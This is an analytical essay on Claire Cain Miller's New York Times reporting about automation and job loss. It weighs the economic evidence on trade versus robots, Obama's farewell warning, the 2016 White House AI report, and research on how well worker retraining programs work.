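# Claire Cain Miller on policy responses to automation: retraining, safety nets and Obama's warnings

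## Miller's reporting and her case that automation is the main cause of job loss

Claire Cain Miller is a New York Times correspondent who writes about gender, families and the future of work for The Upshot, the paper's section for data-based analysis of policy and economics. According to the short biography in Key Step Media's *Claire Cain Miller*, she joined The Times in 2008, first covered the technology industry, and was on the team that won the 2018 Pulitzer Prize for public service for its reporting on workplace sexual harassment.

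Between December 2016 and May 2017 Miller wrote a run of articles about automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that employers used to pay people to do, and about how governments should respond to it. The main ones are:

- *The long-term jobs killer is not China. It's automation*, December 21, 2016, on the causes of job loss
- *A Darker Theme in Obama's Farewell: Automation Can Divide Us*, January 12, 2017, on the outgoing president's warning
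- *How to Beat the Robots*, March 7, 2017, on possible remedies
- *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs*, March 28, 2017, on a study of industrial robots
- *How to Prepare for an Automated Future*, May 3, 2017, on education and training

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the work has gone, not because of poor performance. Retraining teaches adults the skills for a different occupation, usually after they lose a job. The safety net consists of public programs that support people with little or no income, such as unemployment benefits, food assistance and Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes). Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

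Miller's choice of remedies depends on her view that American workers have lost jobs and raises more because of machines than because of imports or a loss of bargaining power. Several economists rejected that view.

### Automation and trade

Miller's December article came out just after Donald Trump won an election on a promise to bring back jobs by clamping down on trade, offshoring and immigration. Miller argued that automation was the bigger threat to jobs. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist and the Labor Department's chief economist under President Clinton, told her that automation had mattered much more than trade over the long haul and that "it's not even close."

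David Autor of M.I.T. is a more interesting source because much of the evidence for damage from trade is his own. Miller cited research by Autor, his colleague Daron Acemoglu and others that estimated the net job loss from trade, particularly with China, at 2 million to 2.4 million in the 2000s. Autor had also found that people in the areas most exposed to imports generally had more unemployment and lower incomes for the rest of their lives. He nevertheless told Miller that automation had a far greater effect over time and would eventually have eliminated those jobs anyway. He gave this judgment in an interview, and "eventually" leaves the timing open, which matters because losing factories over five years affects a town differently from losing them over thirty.

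The best evidence in the article concerns steel, though that is only one industry. American steel lost 400,000 workers, three-quarters of its work force, between 1962 and 2005, yet its shipments did not decline. Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker traced this to the minimill, a plant that melts scrap in an electric furnace instead of using ore. The effect remained when they controlled for international trade, unionization, management practices and job losses in the Midwest. If imports had been the main cause, shipments should have fallen too.

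Miller's other number is much shakier. She cited an analysis from Ball State University in Indiana that put about 13 percent of manufacturing job losses down to trade and the rest to productivity gains from automation. Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj published that analysis in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015). In a commentary for Ball State University, Hicks explained that the estimate covers 2000 to 2010 and comes from "a bit of algebra and data". The algebra is a version of an accounting identity:

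growth in employment = growth in output − growth in output per worker

If an industry's output grows by 1 percent a year and its output per worker grows by 4 percent, it must lose about 3 percent of its jobs each year. This is true by definition, so it cannot identify the cause of the losses. Imports that drive the most labor-intensive plants out of business also raise average output per worker, and this method then counts the lost jobs as the result of productivity growth.

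The economist Douglas Campbell objected to the starting date in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2017), a blog post with nearly the same title as the report. Productivity growth was, if anything, slower after 2000 than before. The same exercise for 1987 to 2000 implies that manufacturing employment would have risen by 60 percent without productivity growth. Yet factory employment was fairly stable in the 1990s, so something other than productivity growth must have changed around 2000.

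Susan Houseman, a labor economist at the Upjohn Institute, challenged the output figures in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018). Statistical agencies adjust output for quality. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for this year's computer than for last year's, 100 of the new machines count as 115 of the old. By that measure, the real output of the computer and electronics industry grew by 19,257 percent between 1977 and 2016, against 45 percent for the rest of manufacturing. The factories were making better computers, but not necessarily more of them or with fewer people. Applied to this industry, the Ball State method yields 3.9 million jobs "not filled due to productivity" from 2000 to 2010, more than five times as many as the industry lost. Houseman calls the claim absurd. Miller's remark that technological advances hit computer and electronics manufacturing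 hardest comes from the same calculation.

The distortion also affects the figures for the whole manufacturing sector. From 1977 to 2016, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than total private employment. Faster productivity growth accounts for 85 percent of that gap in the published statistics, and for 39 percent when Houseman excludes computers.

The 13 percent estimate therefore deserves little weight, but estimates from those who blame trade are no more reliable. In an earlier report, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank close to the labor movement, attributed 3.6 million lost manufacturing jobs to trade deficits between 2000 and 2007, more than the 3.4 million that manufacturing lost on net in those years. Studies that compare regions are more informative. Houseman cites one by Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that links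 a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to Chinese imports, which are only one of the ways trade can eliminate jobs. Houseman reads the literature as showing that trade and globalization were the major factor in the collapse of the 2000s, and that nobody has found automation speeding up in that decade.

Defenders of the productivity explanation usually point to farming. *Do Not Blame Trade for the Decline in Manufacturing Jobs*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that agriculture's share of employment fell from 40 percent in 1900 to just over 1 percent in 2019 as output per worker soared. Houseman replies that the comparison works only if demand for manufactured goods is limited, as demand for food is, and that since 2000 American consumption of manufactured goods has grown faster than consumption of services. But Katz was talking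 about the long run, and manufacturing's share of private employment peaked at 35 percent in 1953, decades before the surge of Chinese imports. Houseman's case is strongest for the years after 2000. Miller's headline is therefore easier to defend for the half century than for the decade that most of Trump's voters had in mind.

### The robot study

In March 2017 Miller reported on *Robots and Jobs*, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated how industrial robots had affected American employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. They counted only reprogrammable machines that work without an operator and can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging. This definition excludes software and single-purpose machines.

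They split the country into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labor markets, and scored each zone's exposure to robots. For each industry, they multiplied the national spread of robots by the industry's share of the zone's employment before the robots arrived, then added up the results. Detroit, with its carmakers, scores highest. They then tested whether employment and wages did worse in zones with high scores. Because an American industry might install robots when it is already in trouble, they used the spread of robots in European industries to isolate the part that came from better technology. Exposed zones had not followed different trends from other zones between 1970 and 1990, and the results held after they controlled for Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and the decline of routine jobs.

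Such a comparison yields only the loss in one place relative to another. To estimate the national loss, the economists needed a model in which robots make cars cheaper and so create some jobs elsewhere. This lowered the estimate from 6.2 jobs lost per robot to 5.6. They got a lower figure, 3 jobs per robot, by counting only the losses in heavily robotized manufacturing and treating the rest as the result of a local fall in spending that need not show up nationally. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the version published in the Journal of Political Economy, gives an estimate near the bottom of this range.

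| Estimate | Jobs lost per added robot | Fall in share of population with a job, per extra robot per 1,000 workers | Fall in wages, same unit | National total, 1990–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, local | 6.2 | 0.37 points | 0.73% | – |
| 2017, national, high | 5.6 | 0.34 points | 0.5% | 670,000 |
| 2017, national, low | 3 | 0.18 points | 0.25% | 360,000 |
| 2020, local | about 6 | 0.39 points | 0.77% | – |
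| 2020, national | 3.3 | 0.2 points | 0.42% | 400,000 |

Miller confused the effect of one robot with the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. She wrote that each robot "per thousand workers" cut local employment by 6.2 workers, but in the working paper 6.2 is the loss from one robot. One more robot per thousand workers meant about 120,000 more machines nationwide. Her sentence is correct only if the 6.2 is also read as a number per thousand workers. It was an easy mistake to make. The NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary from the bureau that issued the working paper, uses the right unit but gives the national figure of 5.6 for a local labor market. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves give a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the footnote that derives the 6.2, but the calculation works only with 0.37.

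Miller's national figures have a bigger problem because they combine two different estimates. She reported a loss of three workers per robot and a total of up to 670,000 manufacturing jobs, but three jobs for each of 120,000 robots makes 360,000. The 670,000 total corresponds to the higher estimate of 5.6 jobs per robot, which covers every sector, not just manufacturing. In the 2020 version of the paper, manufacturing accounts for little more than a third of the local decline in jobs, and the rest is in businesses such as construction firms, shops and personal services.

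The sharpest dispute was over Miller's statement that the study added to the evidence that automation had been a bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs than trade or offshoring. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens quoted it in EPI's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017) and pointed to a footnote in the working paper, where Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that Chinese imports lowered employment by about 1 percentage point in a commuting zone with average exposure, roughly three times the effect of robots. (The 2020 version has 2.5 times.) Most of the growth in those imports came after 1999, and Mishel and Bivens calculated that from 1999 to 2007 trade with China did four times as much damage per year as robots. They also noted that even a loss of 670,000 jobs to robots over 17 years is only about 40,000 a year.

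EPI is right on this point. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effect on jobs from computers and other capital equipment, so their study doesn't support the reply that robots are a small part of automation and therefore understate its effect on jobs. They did establish that robots hurt particular places badly, and EPI calls the local estimates high-quality. It objects to the national estimates, which depend on a model that assumes competitive labor markets and full employment at both ends of the period. Autor, whom Miller quoted, praised the paper's care but did not think it "the last word on its subject".

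### Slow productivity and weak bargaining power

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, had gone further in January. In response to Miller's column on Obama's farewell address, he wrote on the CEPR website that "just about every part of the story is wrong." He argued that automation means more output per worker, so productivity growth measures it, and productivity growth had been very slow. He also argued that fast productivity growth need not hurt workers. It averaged almost 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, when unemployment was generally low and wages rose quickly because strong unions secured a share of the gains. Baker blamed later wage stagnation on policy: the decline of unions, which Canada largely avoided; interest rate increases by the Federal Reserve to slow hiring; longer patents; and rules that protect the pay of doctors and financiers.

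According to EPI, productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2007 to 2016, compared with 3.3 percent in the postwar boom, and investment in computers and software also slowed. Wages had grown well in the late 1990s, when that investment was surging.

Miller partly answered this in her March article. She acknowledged that it was puzzling for machines to replace workers while productivity stood still, but wrote that productivity had been rising faster in manufacturing, where the robots are, than elsewhere. Houseman's work weakens this reply, because most or all of manufacturing's lead disappears when the computer industry is excluded. But it also weakens the first step of Baker's argument. If output per worker is a poor measure of automation, its stalling doesn't show that automation has stalled, and a national average can easily miss what happened in Detroit.

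Baker's second step does not depend on the productivity figures, and it is the more serious challenge to Miller. However, the two causes may not be separate. Mishel and Bivens themselves consider a case in which robots displace workers mainly in unionized industries, which weakens the unions and so lowers wages.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause of the problem. If machines have made a worker's skills obsolete, new skills are the natural answer. If employers hold down pay because workers cannot bargain, training changes who gets the few good jobs but doesn't create more of them. Mishel and Bivens did not object to training or a stronger safety net, but wrote that the main difficulty for displaced workers is "getting training that leads to a good job". Their priorities were full employment, a higher minimum wage and collective bargaining. They also granted that a universal basic income,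 a regular cash payment to everyone, might be the only policy left if technology ever made some people unemployable at a living wage, but they saw no sign of that happening.

Miller was closer to her critics than Baker's attack suggests. Her December article listed stronger unions, a higher minimum wage and more public-sector jobs as well as retraining and college degrees. Displaced workers also need some of the same help whether or not automation is the main cause of job loss. Houseman cites research finding that long-serving workers laid off by distressed firms lost on average a quarter of their earlier income over the long term, and more where the local labor market was weak.

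## Obama's farewell warning and the White House report behind it

Barack Obama gave his farewell address in Chicago on January 10, 2017, ten days before Donald Trump took office. The speech was about the state of American democracy, and only two of its sentences dealt directly with automation. In *Farewell Address*, Obama (2017) argued that democracy needs a basic sense of solidarity and then discussed what was weakening that solidarity. He put economic inequality first, then race relations and people's habit of listening only to those who already agree with them.

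Obama began the economic part by saying that unemployment was near a ten-year low and that wages and incomes were rising again. But he said the top 1 percent had amassed a bigger share of wealth and income, and laid-off factory workers and struggling waitresses had come to believe that the government served only the powerful. He called this "a recipe for more cynicism and polarization in our politics." He agreed that trade should be fair as well as free, but said the next wave of economic dislocations would come from "the relentless pace of automation," not from overseas.

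Obama's answer was a "new social compact". It would guarantee all children the education they need, give workers the power to unionize for better wages, update the safety net, and change the tax code so that the corporations and people who gain most from the new economy meet their obligations to the country. He was willing to argue about how to reach these goals, but he warned that division would sharpen if the country did not create opportunity for everyone.

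The sentence about the next wave is a forecast, so evidence that Chinese imports destroyed more factory jobs than robots did before 2007 does not contradict it. Obama was less careful in his last interview as president, a podcast with four of his former aides. According to GeekWire, he said that the jobs then disappearing were "primarily going away because of automation" and that the data showed this. Houseman reads the data the opposite way for the factory jobs lost in the 2000s. In the same interview, Obama raised the idea of sharing jobs so that everybody has work, because work gives people dignity as well as money.

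### Miller's framing of the speech

In *A Darker Theme in Obama's Farewell*, published two days after the address, Miller described the struggle to help people hurt by technological change as a darker theme beneath the speech's nostalgia and hope. She contrasted Obama with Trump, who tended to blame trade, offshoring and immigration. The contrast was accurate, and a reporter on the future of work had good reason to pick out those two sentences.

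She also attributed claims to Obama that are not in the transcript. She wrote that, in his view, trade, offshoring and immigration divert attention from "the bigger culprit", automation, but he did not rank the causes of past job losses. In the closest passage, he warned against treating every economic issue as a fight between the white middle class and an undeserving minority, and named the wealthy as the winners. Miller also wrote that he said the inequality caused by automation drives cynicism and polarization. Obama did blame inequality, but he did not say that automation had caused it. Miller thus presented his forecast as an explanation of the past, which is the part of the story that Baker attacked.

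To show that technological change would soon be a problem for many more people, Miller turned to a July 2016 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, which had used government data to analyze the tasks in 800 jobs:

| Share of work activities | Type of work | Susceptibility to automation |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | Predictable physical work, collecting data, processing data | High |
| 28% | Unpredictable physical work, interacting with people | Lower, but still at risk |
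| 21% | Expert decisions, creative work, managing people | Safe for now |

Food service ranked as the most threatened industry because 73 percent of its tasks could be automated, even though services as a whole looked safer than manufacturing.

These are shares of activities, not jobs, and most jobs mix several kinds of activity. The 51 percent is the size of the most exposed categories, not the amount of work that machines could take over. Miller's December article cited a lower McKinsey figure for the work machines could take over with existing technology, 45 percent. Neither figure comes with a date, so neither is evidence for the word "soon".

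### The December 2016 report

Miller's other main source was the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published on December 20, 2016, three weeks before the address. Staff from five White House bodies wrote it, including the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the Domestic Policy Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CEA chair Jason Furman was one of five officials who signed the opening letter.

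The White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* was a sequel to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a broader document on the technology and public policy toward it that the administration published in October 2016. According to a White House web post with the same title as the sequel, the October report had recommended a study of the economic effects by the end of the year.

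The best-known figure in the December report is its range of 9 to 47 percent for the share of American jobs under threat over the next decade or two. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced the higher figure by asking experts on artificial intelligence (AI) which occupations foreseeable technology could replace, then adding up the people who work in them. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, objected that an occupation consists of many tasks, and a worker who loses some of them to a machine may keep the job and spend more time on the others. They counted only the jobs that would disappear completely and arrived at 9 percent.

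The CEA's estimate of the jobs threatened by driverless vehicles depended on how much of each job was driving. About 506,000 Americans drove buses for schools or for clients such as elderly and disabled people. Because a school bus driver also looks after children, the CEA counted only 30 to 40 percent of these jobs as threatened, or 152,000 to 202,000. It counted 80 to 100 percent of long-distance trucking jobs, since those drivers do little besides drive. Across all driving occupations, it counted 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million jobs as threatened. The CEA did not subtract any new jobs that the technology might create, and it warned that adoption could take decades.

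Even 47 percent is less extraordinary than it sounds. Shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses normally create slightly more. At that rate, losses equal to 47 percent of the total take about two years. The White House staff worried more about how quickly jobs would be lost and whether the losses would be concentrated in occupations that people find hard to leave. They also expected the lowest-paid workers to suffer most. Using Frey and Osborne's ratings, the CEA put 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour at high risk, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40.

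The policy half of the report has three strategies:

1. Invest in AI and develop it for its benefits, through public research money, a larger and more diverse AI workforce, and competition among firms. Productivity growth had fallen from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1 percent in the decade after 2005, and Furman's biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it.
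2. Educate and train Americans for the jobs of the future, from preschool to retraining for adults.
3. Aid workers in the transition and give them more power to share in growth. This covers the safety net, wage insurance, the minimum wage, overtime pay, unions, housing and licensing rules that keep people from moving to new work, and higher taxes on capital.

### Miller's account compared with the text

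Miller's January summary is recognizable but gloomier than the original. She gave higher wages and more leisure as the best case, while the Executive Office of the President called that combination "the most plausible outcome" for a wide range of workers, though it added that much would depend on policy. This is the most misleading difference, because it changes what a reader would expect to happen. Her worst case is milder than the report's most extreme scenario. She quoted a line about many more workers needing help because their skills "no longer match the demands of the job market", which comes from the White House post and differs slightly from the report's wording. She left out the report's page on "the end of work", a scenario the staff labeled speculative, in which AI drastically reduces the need for human labor.

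Miller also dropped a condition from a warning she quoted to show that the consequences of automation could be dire. She wrote that the country risked "leaving millions of Americans behind" and losing its economic lead, but the original says this will happen *if* the United States fails to improve at educating children and retraining adults. The omission did not exaggerate the number of people at risk, because elsewhere the staff expected millions to suffer hardship in the short run without new policies. It matters more for the economic lead. The staff regarded AI as a source of American economic strength and thought bad schools and poor training endangered the country's position, but a reader of the shortened quotation would think the danger came from AI itself.

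Miller also makes a smaller historical error. She writes that Americans in 1951 had on average spent 6.2 years longer in school than people born 75 years before that date, but the report compares people born in 1951 with people born in 1876. The parallel with industrialization still holds. However, people born in 1951 still had to go through school, so the gain reached the work force a couple of decades later than her sentence implies. That delay matters for a remedy meant to help people who are losing their jobs now.

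Miller also wrote that the country spends half what it did 30 years ago on apprenticeships and retraining. The report's figure is less than half as much relative to the size of the economy, for a category that includes help with job searches. If an economy doubles in size and the share it spends on something halves, the amount spent stays the same. Her sentence therefore describes a budget cut, when spending may only have failed to keep pace with the economy. The policy argument hardly changes, since a larger economy has more workers to retrain.

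Finally, she wrote that 9 to 47 percent of jobs could be "affected". That is the wrong word for the lower figure, which covers only jobs that would vanish, because the OECD researchers thought that many more would change. Miller did not explain the gap between the two numbers, so it looks like simple ignorance about the future, although much of it comes from disagreement about what to count.

The White House report only partly supports Miller's description of education as "the main solution the White House advocated". In a speech that the report reprints as an argument against a universal basic income, Furman said the goal should be "first and foremost" to foster skills, training, job-search assistance and other institutions that get people into work. But the report does not rank its three strategies, and the one on aid and bargaining power takes up more pages than the one on education. The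 staff also pointed out that other rich countries had seen similar technological change with a smaller rise in inequality, which suggested to them that policies and institutions made the difference. Even in Miller's historical example, extra schooling explained only 14 percent of the annual growth in productivity.

Her summary fairly describes how the White House hoped to keep people employed, but it is too narrow on how it hoped to keep them decently paid. She mentioned unemployment benefits and wage insurance, but presented stronger unions and a tax overhaul as "other policy ideas" from Obama's speech. His staff had proposed both in the report three weeks earlier, so the speech was much closer to the report than her readers could have known.

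### The political reception

Miller wrote that the Trump administration would probably not agree with many of these remedies. Her December article already contained signs of this. Trump had told technology executives to "keep going with the incredible innovation", and Andrew Puzder, his choice for labor secretary, had praised robots for never taking a vacation or showing up late.

At an event held by the news site Axios on March 24, 2017, the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, was asked about AI taking human jobs. He replied that "it's not even on our radar screen" and put the prospect 50 to 100 years away, according to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017), adding that he was optimistic. Fortune (2017) reported outrage at the remark, which came the same week that the accounting firm PwC estimated that 38 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation by 2030.

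Four days later Miller contrasted Mnuchin's comment with Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots. The comparison is a little unfair, as she partly conceded, because he was talking about AI and most of the machines in the study did not use it. If he meant machines with human-level general intelligence, his view was fairly close to that of Obama's staff, who thought such machines unlikely within 20 years. But they also expected narrower systems to outperform people at more and more tasks well before then, with effects on drivers and cashiers, and Mnuchin's timetable left no reason to prepare for that.

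Trump's second administration remains optimistic but no longer treats the subject as remote. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the White House dismissed warnings of mass job loss. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, insisted that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them. In April 2026, however, Trump asked the Labor Department to review federal retraining programs so that they would serve "emerging industries and companies". Pierre Yared, the acting chairman of the CEA, spoke of minimizing "temporary disruption" but warned against any policy that could hamper innovation.

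Garekar found that by June policymakers were considering government equity stakes in AI companies (*AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, 2026). In September Trump publicly dismissed concerns about AI safety as a "HOAX", while officials privately debated whether the technology could destabilize the economy, according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which relied on New York Times reporting.

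Obama returned to the subject that month at a private fundraiser, where he told donors that rapid AI development in corporate hands "can be dangerous" without stronger oversight, according to The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it's too late* (2026). Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reported that he wanted Democrats to campaign on AI and think about its economic effects "in very concrete ways". If jobs were going to be displaced, he asked, "Where is that going to hit? How are we going to respond?"

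In 2016, Obama's staff had expected automation to threaten mainly low-paid workers without degrees. A decade later, the concern has shifted to higher-paid workers. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that layoffs had risen significantly in the information sector and that recent graduates seemed likely to be among the first hit, although unemployment was still low by historical standards. At Colgate University in mid-September, Obama joined the experts warning about risks to skilled professions, the Swedish business site Realtid reported (Stenlund, 2026, *Obama varnar för AI:s jobbslakt*).

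## Education and retraining as remedies

In theory, education protects people from automation by teaching them skills that machines lack, or skills for working alongside machines. Preschools and elementary schools teach the reading, arithmetic and social skills on which later learning depends. Colleges prepare young adults for jobs that are harder to automate. Apprenticeships combine paid work with instruction, so apprentices learn something that at least one employer wants. Retraining is the hardest, because it starts after workers have lost their jobs, when they have bills to pay and may have spent decades in another occupation.

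### The White House proposals

Obama's Executive Office of the President wanted to expand four education and retraining remedies. Its report began with preschool because children from low-income families start kindergarten more than a year behind their peers in language skills, and children who start behind tend to stay behind. The United States ranked 28th of 38 countries for the share of four-year-olds in early education. But preschool is a slow response to automation, since a child who was four when the report came out won't turn 22 until 2034.

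Obama had also proposed two years of free community college, which could benefit 9 million more students if every state took part. His staff thought that displaced workers might use it too, so the plan was partly a retraining program. In 2014, he had set a goal of doubling the number of apprenticeships within five years. His staff cited research that apprentices earn up to $300,000 more than their peers over a lifetime. Employers choose their apprentices, though, so some of that difference may be due to who is chosen rather than what they learn.

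The most ambitious figure concerned retraining. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal job-training law, paid to train only about 175,000 people a year. The Executive Office of the President suggested raising its funding sixfold, from $3 billion to $18 billion, which would match Germany's spending as a share of the economy. A footnote gives the calculation:

($18 billion − $3 billion) ÷ $6,000 per person = 2.5 million more people a year

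Funding would rise sixfold but the number of trainees would rise about fifteenfold, to nearly 2.7 million, because the staff assumed that all the new money would go to training. Most of the existing money pays for other things, since training 175,000 people at $6,000 each costs only about $1 billion. On these assumptions, the government would need little more than a year to retrain everyone in the driving jobs that the staff considered threatened.

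The result depends heavily on the price per trainee. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, put federal spending on training vouchers at $500 million for around 200,000 people, or $2,500 each, so $6,000 looks generous for a short course but low for a long one. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for trade-displaced workers that lapsed in 2022, spent about $10,000 a year on each trainee for two years. At $20,000 each, $15 billion would train 750,000 people. The calculation counts everyone who takes a course, whether or not they find better work afterward.

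### Miller's changing view of retraining

In her December 2016 and January 2017 articles, Miller listed retraining among the remedies without reservation. But in March, in *How to Beat the Robots*, she called government retraining programs "confusing and often ineffective" and added that many companies won't train workers whom a rival might poach. She supported the first point with a quote from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, who told her, "It's bipartisan judgment that it doesn't work." He added that people "are not that malleable." Miller named no study of retraining, although she cited a review of 40 programs in the same article to support government-subsidized jobs.

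Cowen thought training works better when workers seek it out themselves. Miller offered some ideas for this kind of training, including free online preparatory courses and a proposal from Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson of M.I.T. for federal loans to attend coding boot camps. But people who seek out training are probably more determined than those who don't, and might have done better anyway.

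Miller was also unenthusiastic about vocational courses and apprenticeships, because many of the jobs they lead to "are probably next in line to be automated." She thought more college degrees could be the most valuable change, but the goal seemed far-fetched when only about a third of Americans had a bachelor's degree. Reaching students as early as elementary school was "perhaps most effective," she wrote, by teaching them coding and statistics, creativity and collaboration, and above all how to learn new things. She was right to be tentative, because the pupils of 2017 were years from looking for work and nobody could yet know whether such lessons would protect them, whereas retraining already had a long record for critics to attack.

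Two months later she published a more hopeful article, *How to Prepare for an Automated Future*. It reported a canvass by the Pew Research Center and Elon University of 1,408 people who work in technology and education. Two-thirds said that new schooling that could successfully train workers for the future would emerge in the next decade.

The respondents' answers are weak evidence that training works, because they were forecasts and didn't measure what happened to the pay of anyone who took a course. People who work in education and technology also have professional reasons to believe in new forms of education. The yes-or-no answers also leave out important qualifications. Danah Boyd of Microsoft Research, for example, had "complete faith" that people could develop the right educational tools but "zero confidence" in the political will to deal with the underlying social and economic conditions.

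Miller gave considerable space to doubts about what education and retraining could achieve in the decade ending in 2027. Some people said that reform would take too much time and money. Beth Corzo-Duchardt, a media historian, pointed out that independent learning suits people from privileged backgrounds, so a system that relies on it would reproduce existing inequality. Others saw no use in training people for jobs that robots would do.

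### Evidence from trials and earnings records

When Miller wrote her March article, better evidence than Cowen's opinion was available. The Labor Department had commissioned a randomized trial of its two main programs for adults and displaced workers under the Workforce Investment Act, WIOA's predecessor. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues, 2016) had presented the first results nine months earlier. Mathematica, the research firm that produced it, followed people for 30 months for the final report, which has the same title.

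Between November 2011 and April 2013, the researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three groups. The 28 local areas in the trial were also chosen at random, so the results apply to the country as a whole.

| What the programs offered | Share who enrolled in any training within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Basic services open to everyone | 34% |
| Basic services and help from staff | 41% |
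| Basic services, help from staff and money for training | 50% |

The second and third groups differ only in the offer of money for training, which raised enrollment by 9 percentage points. Many people without the offer paid for courses themselves or found other funding, and many who had the offer never used it. Such a small gap in enrollment makes any effect hard to detect. If training raised a person's pay by $1,000 a quarter, the group's average would rise by only $90. Mathematica found no significant difference in earnings between the two groups and called the evidence on training inconclusive. Over the follow-up period, training seemed to cost more than it returned, mainly because people earned less while they studied.

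Two details support Miller's doubts about vocational courses. Of the people with access to training money who trained for a specific occupation, only 41 percent found a job in it. They were also more likely than the other groups to choose truck driving, a field in which Obama's staff expected driverless vehicles to threaten most long-distance jobs.

Help from staff had better results. In the surveys, people who received it earned $7,100 more over 30 months than those with basic services only, a gain of 20 percent. In government earnings records, which leave out self-employment but don't depend on memory, the gain was $3,300 over 36 months, or 7 percent. The lower figure is easier to believe, since the average person in the group got only 27 more minutes of one-on-one help. Even so, Mathematica judged the services a good investment for job seekers and taxpayers. "Often ineffective" was therefore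 too sweeping a description of the programs, and it was unproven for the training itself. "Confusing" is better supported, since Jacobs and Canedy cite research that describes a voucher system with more than 75,000 courses and no comparable data on how well they work.

Trade Adjustment Assistance allows a sharper test of retraining because workers' chances of getting help depended partly on who handled their case. Laid-off workers petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether they had lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, even for similar workers from the same industry. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used these differences to compare workers, with Census earnings data on about 300,000 of them.

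Workers who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. But their annual advantage shrank, and after ten years both groups were earning the same amount per year. The gains faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman thinks the skills went out of date. He kept the main estimates in the 2022 version of the paper.

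The program also cost about $50,000 a worker over two years, including tuition and extended unemployment benefits of about $15,000 a year. That was about as much as the worker gained. Hyman estimates an annual rate of return of 0 to 9.1 percent, which he considers a lower bound because some of the approved workers in his calculation never used the benefits.

Hyman recounts that an earlier evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues had found little benefit. They compared participants in the program with similar people who received only unemployment insurance. Their subjects lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished training during the Great Recession, and the researchers followed them for only four years. They also could not rule out that the two groups differed in ways the data did not capture. Results like these may lie behind Cowen's "bipartisan judgment." Hyman's results challenge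 the claim that people are not malleable. In the hardest-hit areas, the program made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industries and 20 points more likely to move to another local labor market.

Sector-based training has produced the largest gains in randomized trials. Providers choose an industry with well-paid jobs, screen applicants, teach them occupational and social skills, and support them along the way. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) examined the trials of such programs for low-wage workers and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent and stayed higher, because participants moved into higher-paying industries and occupations. Miller had quoted the lead author, Lawrence Katz, on automation and trade.

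In WorkAdvance, one of the trials, results depended heavily on the provider. According to MDRC, a research organization that evaluated it, 2,564 people enrolled with four providers, and the early results showed gains for some programs in some years. Per Scholas, the most experienced provider, produced large and consistent gains, while St. Nicks Alliance produced none. The program cost between $5,200 and $6,700 a person, close to the White House's $6,000, so that figure was realistic for good training. It is much less clear that the country could find enough good providers for 2.5 million more people a year. The providers also screened applicants before the lottery, so the results apply to people who passed, not to everyone who loses a job. And if a region has a limited number of well-paid openings, a trainee who gets one may take it from somebody else.

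None of these trials concerned AI. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) came closer in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, using records from federal training programs between 2012 and 2023. They matched trainees from occupations with many tasks that AI could do to similar people who had received only job-search help. These trainees gained about $1,470 a quarter, roughly 15 percent of average pay in the sample. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained 29 percent less than those who trained for more general work.

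The result is encouraging but less secure than one from a randomized trial, because caseworkers decided who could train and may have picked the more promising applicants. The economists started with 1.6 million periods of training and analyzed 108,215, partly because most records lacked occupation codes. They also included only people who had earnings in every quarter they examined, before and after the program, so the estimate can't show whether training helps someone find a job. Most of these workers had not lost their jobs to AI. In an interview with The Harvard Gazette, co-author Karen Ni listed cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives among the most common exposed occupations, and said people could have lost their jobs for any reason. She warned against concluding that everyone should take a training course.

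Hyman and colleagues later extended the data to 2024 and found that the gain for exposed workers had grown from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, though in the first version they had emphasized tight labor markets, in which employers hire people they would otherwise pass over. If the gains came from a shortage of workers, they will shrink when hiring slows, which is when displaced workers most need them.

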